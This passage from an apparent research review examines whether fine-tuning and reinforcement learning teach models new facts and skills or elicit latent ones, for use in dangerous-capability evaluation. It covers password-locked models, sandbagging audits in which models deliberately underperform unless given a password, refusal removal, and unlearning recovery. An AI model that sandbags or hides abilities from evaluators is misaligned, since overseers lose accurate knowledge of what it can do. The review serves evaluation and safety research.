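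Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* by repeating the 2024 design on open-weight models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested them on other HighlyKnown facts. The table shows the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for each set of layers they trained.

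| What they trained | New facts | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All layers, no new facts in the data | not applicable | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model about 95% of the new facts, but accuracy on held-out known facts fell about 15 points from its peak during training. Fine-tuning without new facts caused no such drop, so the new facts caused the decline. Training only the attention layers taught the model how to answer the questions but almost none of the new facts.

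That last result might help evaluators interpret dangerous-knowledge tests. If training only the attention layers produced most of the gain on such a test, the gain would be unlikely to come from newly taught facts. But this extrapolates from short questions and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Models trained this way also scored slightly lower on known facts, so the method might miss some of a model's existing knowledge.

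Kaplan and colleagues then prevented most of the forgetting with self-distillation. They briefly trained the model on known facts, froze a copy, and penalised the model during further training whenever its probabilities moved away from the copy's. The drop on held-out known facts shrank from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Forgetting is therefore not a reliable obstacle to adding knowledge.

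The researchers considered three explanations for the forgetting. New facts might teach the model a habit of answering without grounds, use up storage space, or interfere with similar facts already in the weights. To distinguish between these, the researchers taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random labels like serial numbers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, even when there were a million. Learning a million facts with realistic names lowered the model's score on held-out real places by 39 points, while the loss with random labels stayed between 0 and 4 points at every scale.

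A general tendency to guess should have done similar damage in both cases, and so should a shortage of storage capacity. The model was also unlikely to run out of capacity. A million answers, each one of about 200 countries, take less than 8 million bits to store, while 1.5 billion parameters can hold about 3 billion bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a vector k, called its key, and each answer has a vector u. The memory is a matrix that adds up the products for all stored facts:

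W = u₁k₁ᵀ + u₂k₂ᵀ + …

To recall a fact, the network multiplies W by the subject's key and chooses the answer that best matches the result. Learning a new fact adds another product to W. When the network looks up an old subject, the new product contributes to the result in proportion to the overlap between the two keys, k_new · k_old. It contributes nothing if the keys are at right angles, but if they are similar, as for Bergadena and Milan, it adds some of the new answer to the old one. Over M new facts, the typical disturbance grows with the square root of the product of M and the average squared overlap, so doubling the overlap increases the disturbance as much as quadrupling the number of facts. The model loses the old fact when the disturbance exceeds the correct answer's lead.

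The model of memory is meant to predict which facts are harmed more, not by how much, and its prediction held in one further test. The researchers invented names at four levels of realism and taught 10,000 facts using the names at each level. As the model predicted, the loss rose with realism, from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. New facts in a specialised field usually resemble facts the model already has about that field, so teaching them would probably harm knowledge close to the subject the attacker cares about.

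Researchers disagree about the role of attention. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that learning new facts about invented people made Qwen2.5-1.5B attend less to the name in a question, whereas attention stayed stable in the models that Zucchet and colleagues trained. The difference may come from the models or from what each group measured. Dang and colleagues also found that when every fact of one type was new, such as every person's university, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Keeping some known facts of the same type in the data reduced the drop, and adding a few near the end of training reversed much of it.

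### Losing access to general abilities

Training on new facts can also appear to damage unrelated abilities. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) fine-tuned three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and answers from technical documents, and separately on 9,600 from biomedical articles. The biomedical articles came out between May and August 2026, after all three models were released, so their findings are very unlikely to have been in the models' pretraining data.

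After a single pass through the data, the models' accuracy on the test questions rose by about 15 percentage points, averaged over both subjects. The questions asked about the taught facts in new words, so the gain reflects more than memorised sentences, though some of it may come from learning what kind of answer was expected. Models trained with LoRA gained only about 5 points with the same number of updates. This fits a pattern of adapters learning less when there is a lot to store, although a different learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

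Scores on five general benchmarks fell by 28.1 points on average. In one model, accuracy at following instructions dropped from 71% to 9%. But the models had mostly kept their knowledge. Scores barely moved on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, where Shi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of asking the model to write a reply. The training answers were short, and the models had started to answer everything briefly. Typical replies to instructions shrank from 190 words to 20, too short to follow a request for a formatted letter or to work through a maths problem.

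When the researchers mixed in the original model's own answers to general instructions, the average decline shrank to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts about as well as before. So fine-tuning can hide abilities as well as reveal them. An evaluator who trains a model on terse facts and then tests it on a long practical task could get a low score because of the training format and wrongly conclude the facts were useless.

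### Teaching through volume and rewording

Question-and-answer pairs may not be the best way to teach a model the facts in a whole body of documents. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. They tested it with 4,609 multiple-choice questions, which it had to answer without seeing the texts.

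Training the model on the texts themselves lowered its accuracy. Training on many paraphrases of them helped, but extra paraphrases soon helped less. Yang and colleagues then had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text and write new passages about how pairs and triplets of them are related. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. Training on two passes through the synthetic text raised the model's accuracy from 39.49% to 56.22%. Random guessing would score 25%, and GPT-4 scored 51.30% without the texts.

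The new passages were not supposed to contain any information beyond the sources. Yang and colleagues think they helped because rewriting rearranges knowledge into a form that is easier to learn. If a book links A with B on one page and B with C on another, a model trained on the book may learn both links but not the one between A and C, which a synthetic passage can state directly. In their mathematical model of this idea, the synthetic text gradually fills in every link that follows from the source, quickly at first and then more slowly, but never adds other links, however much text is generated.

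Later work has improved the method considerably. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose ways to study each document, such as making a timeline or inventing quiz questions, and then write the study material. They compared this with other ways of teaching Llama 3.1 8B the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 obscure factual questions. For each method that used synthetic text, they generated about 4 billion words.

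| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| The articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Self-designed study material | 66.3% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 65.9% |

With the best training material, the trained model did as well without the article as the original model did with the article in its context. This gain can't all be counted as teaching. Lin and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because every mainstream model has seen it several times in pretraining, so some of the gain may have come from strengthening traces of the articles already in the model. The results on invented places and 2026 biomedical articles are better evidence of teaching, though the gains from the biomedical articles were much smaller.

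In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same QuALITY texts as Yang and colleagues. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents and synthetic questions with explained answers. At 700 million tokens, accuracy reached 67.0%, slightly better than retrieval, in which software finds the relevant passages and puts them in the prompt.

One of their experiments separates teaching facts from teaching recall. They replaced the questions about the stories with questions about unrelated medical documents, and the mixture still worked better than synthetic versions of the stories alone. Since the medical questions contained nothing about the stories, they must have helped the model to recall and use what it had learned from the synthetic versions. Questions about the stories themselves worked better still, so those questions supplied facts too. Even when every fact is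 new, part of the final score can therefore come from eliciting facts that the same training has just taught.

Han and colleagues estimate that a model with 14 billion parameters needs 102 times as much synthetic text as source text to match retrieval, while one with 1.7 billion needs 813 times as much. They extrapolated these figures from runs that stopped at 88 million tokens, about 50 times the source text. If the amount needed keeps falling as models get much larger, teaching them a specialised literature would take less data than the experiments on small models suggest.

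*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) still describes learning from small specialised collections as highly data-inefficient, and contrasts it with the 1,000 worked examples that were enough to bring out reasoning ability. That comparison is fair for data, but the training used modest compute. Two passes through 455 million tokens is less than a billion tokens, while developers train leading open models on 15 trillion.

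Yang also asks whether the improvement was real learning or came from GPT-4, a much stronger model that wrote the training text. Lin and colleagues' model learned from material it designed itself, which suggests that a stronger teacher isn't always necessary. But Han and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model learned more from text written by a 70-billion-parameter model than from text it wrote itself. Whether a stronger teacher is needed matters to an attacker mainly because a commercial model might refuse to write the material.

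Lin and colleagues also found that recall of the original articles fell substantially when they added other Wikipedia articles to the training set, up to 16 times as many. They restored recall by making the training more like pretraining, with larger updates and much more ordinary text mixed in. They eventually trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion synthetic tokens covering all of Wikipedia, and it beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on factual questions. Few attackers could afford to train at that scale, and it can hardly be called fine-tuning.

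### From isolated facts to practical expertise

Isolated facts allow clean experiments, as the railway dates showed. These experiments provide strong enough evidence to reject the claim that fine-tuning only brings out what is already in the model, but much weaker evidence about whether a model could help someone complete a difficult piece of work.

Lin and colleagues tested a model on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. Training on study material raised its accuracy from 3.9% to 66.2% on questions that only require finding a piece of information, but only from 6.0% to 26.8% on the whole benchmark, which also includes numerical and logical reasoning. The untrained model scored 44.4% on the whole benchmark when it had the relevant documents in its prompt, so the model could reason better with facts it was reading than with facts it had learned in training. Teaching a model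 new facts may therefore help it much less on a practical task that depends on many of them at once than on a quiz about the same facts.

In another respect, experiments with isolated facts may make teaching look harder than it is. In the medical code experiments, each fact had to be taught separately. Facts in a real field are often connected, as with the opening dates of stations on a single branch line, so learning a few can help a model answer many questions correctly.

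Anyone who trains a model on question-and-answer facts must already have the answers or documents that contain them. For looking up a single fact, those documents may be nearly as useful as the fine-tuned model. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, they were slightly more useful: the model before fine-tuning scored 60.35% with retrieval, while the fine-tuned model scored 56.22% from memory. Teaching facts would help an attacker more if the model could combine them, apply them to a new case or identify which one explains a failed attempt. Scoring answers against a list of correct ones doesn't test those skills.

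## Experiments on teaching models new skills

Held-out questions are less useful for telling new skills from latent ones than for telling new facts from latent ones, because practice on some problems helps with others in either case. Researchers have therefore relied on indirect evidence, such as how few examples a model needs, or whether the original model ever succeeds in many attempts.

### A thousand examples

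In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning for conversation teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen answers, most of them from online forums, and asked people to compare its replies with those of other systems on 300 prompts. People liked its replies at least as much as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer them to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. But people's preferences between replies to requests such as planning a trip don't show whether fine-tuning can teach a hard skill.

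In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) also used 1,000 examples, this time difficult questions in mathematics and science. They had a Google reasoning model write out its reasoning and answer for each question, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the results. The training took 26 minutes on 16 specialised chips. It raised the model's score from 8 to 15 on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on a set of PhD-level science questions. The model solved 17 of the AIME problems when software inserted the word "Wait" to keep it from finishing its reasoning too early.

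Muennighoff and colleagues think the model had seen a great deal of reasoning in its trillions of tokens of pretraining data, and that fine-tuning just activated an ability it already had. Two of their other findings fit this explanation. A model trained on the full pool of 59,000 examples solved only one more AIME problem than the model trained on 1,000, though its training took over 50 times as much computation. A grader also judged barely half of the answers in the 1,000 examples correct, so the examples can't have been a very reliable source of mathematics.

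Muennighoff and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and didn't test it directly. A thousand long solutions can contain a lot of information. The choice of examples also mattered, since a random thousand from the same pool produced only 11 correct answers. DeepSeek's comparable model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%, so the small set can't have brought out everything that fine-tuning can achieve. Muennighoff and colleagues also took 64 answers per question from the original model and picked the most common one, which couldn't match the fine-tuned model. But a model can sometimes produce the correct answer even when its most common answer is wrong.

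### What the original model can do in many attempts

Reinforcement learning provides no worked solutions, so every full solution the model learns from is one it produced itself. The pass@k argument is based on this. A model that solves a task in 1% of attempts will solve it at least once in 256 attempts about 92% of the time. If training raises its single-attempt success rate to 92%, an ordinary test will show a large improvement, but sampling 256 answers from the original model would have yielded a correct one just as often. The training may only have made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce.

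Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this argument to models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually passed them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

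They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, during training. The table shows the share of 821 held-out competition problems that it solved.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The second column falls while the first rises, which can happen when training makes a model more reliable on some problems but much less likely to solve others. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 1% of the time before training, then solve one every time and the other once in 100,000 attempts. Its average success rate on a single attempt would rise from 1% to 50%. But its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts would fall from 92% to about 50%, because it would rarely use the approach that worked on the second problem.

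The evidence that the original model catches up with the trained model is stronger than the evidence that it overtakes it. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and three of them ended up very slightly above the original model at 256 attempts on the same held-out problems. Their claim that the trained model's solutions all exist in the original model's distribution rests partly on a finding that the original model assigned high probability to those solutions, which they checked on only two problems. The overlap in solved problems is more convincing. On AIME 2024, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

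Guessing could make the original model look better than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the grade-school test, the original model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME it did so for 5 of 6, excluding one ambiguous case. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests, so guessing is nearly useless. Lucky guesses probably inflate the original model's results a little, especially on AIME, but they can't explain the overall pattern.

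*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) shows how reinforcement learning can produce a large gain without a new method. The researchers invented a number system and taught a small Qwen model to solve problems in it by working either forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each method suits one of two problem types. A model that had learned both methods initially chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning on harder problems raised its accuracy on those problems from 47.0% to 95.7%, mostly because the model learned when to use each method. A model that knew only the forward method went from 57.0% to 58.3% and never discovered the backward one.

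### Tasks the original model never solved

If reinforcement learning needs successes, it should fail on a task that the model never solves. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt is scored as

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

An attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. (In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

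Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this obstacle. They trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 points on average, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. They then gave the models a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of their ability, followed by reinforcement learning, and repeated this for three rounds. The share rose to 9.8 points above that of the original models.

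This result is hard to classify. By the pass@k test, the models gained abilities they had lacked, but they needed a teacher's help with only about 60 problems, far fewer than the thousand examples that Muennighoff and colleagues took as a sign of elicitation. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed the original model at every number of attempts, and concluded that a stronger teacher can pass on new ways of reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained on a stronger model's solutions, so the two groups may disagree more about which test to use than about the evidence.

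A teacher isn't always necessary. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for describing factories, so no model could have seen a program in it during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. If its average success rate had been above about one in 4,000, at least one of those 12,800 attempts would very probably have succeeded.

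Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, as expected. Sun and colleagues then rewarded programs for each test case passed. After this warm-up, they returned to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model solved the whole family of puzzles.

This is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can do more than make a model's existing successes more frequent. The partial rewards let the model improve before it had solved anything. Because all its programs depend on the same weights, making near-misses more likely can also make complete solutions more likely. It is still debatable how new the skill was, since the prompt explained the language and the model already knew how to program, so it may have had most of what it needed. On a harder family of puzzles, the same warm-up left the success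 rate at zero.

The length of training also matters, since a researcher who had stopped 400 steps after the warm-up would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task. ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to Sun and colleagues, this extended what a model could solve on puzzles with shapes made of letters, where the original model did badly. But in the run that Yue and colleagues followed, longer training made the result at 256 attempts worse. Whether more steps help or hurt seems to depend on whether they let the model reach new solutions or only make it repeat old ones more often.

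### Combining known skills

A model might know every step of a task and still be unable to put the steps together. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Yuan and colleagues tested this with simple operations on strings of text. They taught a model individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught it the combinations, and the ability carried over to new settings.

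Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems didn't improve their model at all, even though it could solve single problems in the invented number system. The model improved substantially if its earlier training had included some chains of two. They note that this conflicts with Yuan's result and conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens an existing ability to combine skills but doesn't create one.

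Qu's own experiments suggest a way to reconcile these findings. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings until they performed each one almost perfectly. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu gave some of the models a few hundred examples of the two operations combined, then trained all of them with the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B and, in the last row, Gemma-3-1B.

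| Model and number of combined examples | One attempt, before | 64 attempts, before | One attempt, after | 64 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, 100 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen, 300 | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Gemma, none | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Qwen could already perform both operations but learned nothing until it had been given some examples that combined them. After 100 such examples, reinforcement learning improved its results both with one attempt and with 64, which the simple concentration account doesn't predict. Gemma seemed as unable to solve the problems as Qwen at the start, but it improved anyway. Qu found that Gemma could solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. That may be as little as one success in 21,000 attempts, which was enough for learning to start. Yuan's model may have had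 a few such successes and Krishnamurthy's none, though nobody has shown that this explains their different results.

Other experiments with combined tasks had similar results. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four string functions in a row. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. A supervised warm-up on combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% with half the training budget. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising separate skills did little for tasks that require switching between them, while practising the combined tasks helped with both kinds of task. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that had learned the separate skills needed less than 10% of the combined examples to learn to combine them.

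How well trained models combine skills in new ways seems to depend on the task. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to use arrangements of operations that were absent from training, although some shapes of expression stayed difficult. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate exercises on features such as gravity and moving walls. It then handled unseen combinations of features 60–70% of the time, up from nearly zero. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that gains on two separate skills didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed both. Sun and colleagues think programs are easier because a model can often join two pieces of code, whereas a mathematical problem may require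 a new idea. The trained models almost always failed on programming and mathematics problems that required a completely different strategy.

In these results, training a model to combine skills falls somewhere between elicitation and teaching. The models already had the individual skills but often lacked the ability to use them together, at least in any form that sampling could find. Training may need to add only a little information to supply that ability, so a low excess description length would not distinguish it from an ability the model had all along.

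Testing operations separately can also make a model seem to lack one that it can sometimes perform. Qu trained some models on F alone and then on 300 combinations that included G. These models scored about zero when asked to perform G by itself, but they sometimes used it correctly within a combination. Reinforcement learning then raised their success on whole problems from below 1% to between 17% and 40%.

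### How rare a success still counts

By Li and Liu's standard of a practical budget, a model that succeeds once in a million attempts usually doesn't have the skill. Sun and colleagues' training made 768 attempts per step, so a model with that success rate would have succeeded about once every 1,300 steps. With plain reinforcement learning at that scale, it would probably have learned nothing in a few hundred steps. Gemma's success rate, perhaps one in 21,000, was high enough for the model to learn. For small experiments, the practical boundary between having a skill and lacking it is somewhere around these rates, and it depends on how many attempts a developer can run.

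The success rate on a whole task can also be a poor measure of what a model knows. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the model gets each one right half the time, independently. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time. Sampling the whole task would suggest that the model had gained a new skill, while sampling the steps would show that it had become more reliable at 20 skills it already had. Both descriptions are accurate. So if a model fails a long task in 256 or even 10,000 attempts before training, that is weak evidence that training then taught it anything it didn't know.

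A rare success is more useful when it is easy to recognise. A person can run a thousand programs and keep the one that works. But if checking each attempt takes a week in a laboratory, a model that is right once in a thousand times is almost worthless. Training that makes it reliable then adds a great deal, even if the model could already produce every correct answer.

### Evidence from inside the model

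Another approach is to change a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text, without changing its weights. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts through a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and its fully trained counterpart, and calculated the difference in their activations. They converted this difference to fit a larger base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and added it to that model's activations while it answered mathematics questions. Accuracy on one mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, compared with 67.8% for the fully trained 14-billion-parameter model.

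In an older and weaker pair of models, a similar adjustment raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 8.0% to 20.1%, compared with 18.2% for the trained version. The adjustment is the same for every question, so it can hardly contain the solutions. The larger model must already have had most of the necessary mathematics, and the adjustment made the model more likely to use it. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that the method works better when the base model has learned more of the relevant ability in pretraining.

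This supports elicitation for the kind of gain Yue and colleagues studied, but it doesn't show that all fine-tuning works this way. The researchers chose the strength of the adjustment by trying different values on separate questions, and matching a trained model's score doesn't prove that the two models solve problems the same way internally. A harder test would be to take the difference between Sun and colleagues' model before and after it learned the factory puzzles, and add it to a larger model that can't solve them. If that failed, it would suggest that the training had built something that a general adjustment towards careful reasoning can't replace.

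### Mathematics, code and hazardous fields

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, programming and artificial puzzles. The experiments on combining skills mostly used models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. None of these studies tested whether fine-tuning taught a model a skill in a hazardous field. The science questions that Muennighoff and colleagues used include biology and chemistry, but answering an exam question is very different from carrying out laboratory work.

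Cybersecurity is probably the risk area most similar to the fields in these experiments. Much of the work is programming, and a computer can often check whether an attempt succeeded, so repeated sampling and reinforcement learning are practical. Wallace and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss included pass@k results for cybersecurity, which allow a direct comparison.

Automatic checks are scarcer in biology, which makes it harder to reward correct attempts and to give the kind of partial credit that made the factory puzzles learnable. Practical work also depends more on specific facts, and a model can't discover a missing fact just by reasoning for longer. Reinforcement learning on biology questions might therefore mostly bring out what a model already knows. But an attacker can combine it with search tools or documents that supply the facts, and the experiments on combined skills suggest that a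 model that has all the separate skills may need only a few examples to start using them together.

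## Models whose knowledge was deliberately hidden

The results of the experiments on skills can be disputed because nobody had a full record of what the original models could do. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to stop showing an ability it has already demonstrated, then testing whether fine-tuning brings it back. Because they know the model had the ability, they can see what elicitation looks like and which methods fail to recover it.

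### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer well only when the prompt contained a particular sentence, the password. Without it, the models imitated the poor answers of a much weaker model. Entering the password confirms that the ability survived, and the score with the password is the target for full recovery. The researchers then tried to restore the ability without the password.

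The main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while MMLU required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because long answers give the model more information and are harder to memorise.

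The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, the locked model did better than that model but often scored far below what it achieved with the password. On the code explanations, even good reference answers left a large gap, which nearly disappeared when the researchers used answers from the strong model that the locked model had learned to copy. An evaluator with poor demonstrations could therefore underestimate an ability that the model fully had.

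Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored ability in the others, and this often worked even when each area had its own password.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code explanation, but only if the locked model's ordinary answers were sometimes good enough to reward. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced anything worth reinforcing. Reinforcement learning can fail to bring out an ability that is certainly in the weights, so its early failure on a task such as the factory puzzles is weak evidence about whether a model had the skill.

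Prompting can fail where fine-tuning succeeds. The locked MMLU model gave bad answers even when its prompt included a correctly answered question, because its training had prepared it for such prompts. Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which adjusts a model's activations as it runs. They tested password-locked models and harder-to-unlock models made with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations on chosen material. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the actual ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. They recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it.

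### When the evaluators don't know what is hidden

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could find hidden abilities without being told where to look. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and another team had to identify those two. Prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a test fully restored both models' hidden performance on that test. The evaluators ran out of time before trying this on the test where it would have exposed the second model.

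The evaluators still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because honest models also improved. One of them gained 10 percentage points on a hard science test after a single demonstration. The underperforming models also gained more than the password had hidden. One gained about 35 points on a cybersecurity test where the password had hidden only 13. The other 22 or so points may have come from other latent ability or from something the demonstration taught, and the two can't be distinguished from the score.

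In one case, the demonstration clearly taught the models something new. Training on one winning game of tic-tac-toe raised the scores of most models, including the honest ones, to nearly 100%. The computer opponent always replied in the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves it had seen in training. An evaluator who considered only how little training was needed would have mistaken this for a latent skill.

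Taylor and colleagues also tried refusal removal. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but test scores mostly got worse. Earlier researchers had restored password-locked models this way, often with training data closer to the test. Still, the result makes it harder to use a refusal-removed model as the baseline for domain capability training. If some ability stays hidden after refusals are gone, later training may reveal it but appear to have taught it.

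### Splitting facts into T and V

Unlearning is a more natural version of this experiment. The developer hopes that the knowledge has gone, and no password exists to check.

Deeb and Roger define what real removal would require. If unlearning completely removes the World Health Organization's founding year, the finished weights should be the same, apart from random variation, as if the model had learned a different year. In mathematical terms,

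I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test. They collect facts that the model knows, none of which helps anyone guess another, and randomly divide them into two sets, T and V. They apply unlearning to both sets, fine-tune the model on T only, and then ask it about V. Training on T can only undo a general tendency not to give answers of that kind, so any recovery on V must come from knowledge still in the weights, as with the railway dates.

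They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods. Gradient difference makes the unwanted text less probable while training on other text to limit the damage. RMU disturbs the model's internal activations on the unwanted subject. The remaining method trains the model on wrong answers. The facts came from pretraining and included the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and a cleaned-up version of WMDP, a multiple-choice proxy benchmark for hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger measured

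recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after training on T ÷ accuracy of the original model on V after the same training

The 88% mentioned earlier is the minimum across all three methods when unlearning did little damage to other knowledge. On the historical dates, accuracy on V came back even after stronger unlearning that cut the model's accuracy on other material to 25%.

The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because a model can score 25% by guessing among four options. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is still 79% of the way from guessing to the original score.

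### A model that never held the facts

The argument fails if T contains clues to V. To check this, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and trained an ordinary model that had never seen them on the people in T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, not far above chance, so learning some of the birth years and getting used to the question format taught it almost nothing about the rest.

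Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on all the birthdays and then applied unlearning. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods. If the model knew nearly all the birthdays beforehand, guessing would give a rate of about 25%, and the score of the model that was never taught them would give a little over 31%. So those two methods seem to have removed almost everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one dataset of this kind, but the result suggests that unlearning may look more effective in experiments that first teach a model invented facts than it would on knowledge from pretraining.

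Another experiment makes it less likely that recovery was low because the test missed hidden birthdays. The researchers taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied gradient difference only to the second half, so the information had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the birthdays fell to 35%, and training on T brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore find such facts when they are present, even when gradient difference has suppressed only some people's birthdays.

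The birthday results are also sensitive to small errors in the dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and the researchers could recover the information after unlearning. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two unlearning methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

The never-taught control covers only the birthdays. For facts from pretraining, Deeb and Roger relied on removing duplicates and related questions, since they had no version of Llama 3 that had never read about the events. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) shows the risk of lacking such a control in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, places and things. A model retrained from the start without the forgotten facts also "recovered" them after the same fine-tuning, so recovery there doesn't prove that anything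 was hidden. This is much less likely with independent facts such as birth years, but many facts in a real scientific field are connected. Filtering the pretraining data can provide the missing control for such fields.

### When little comes back

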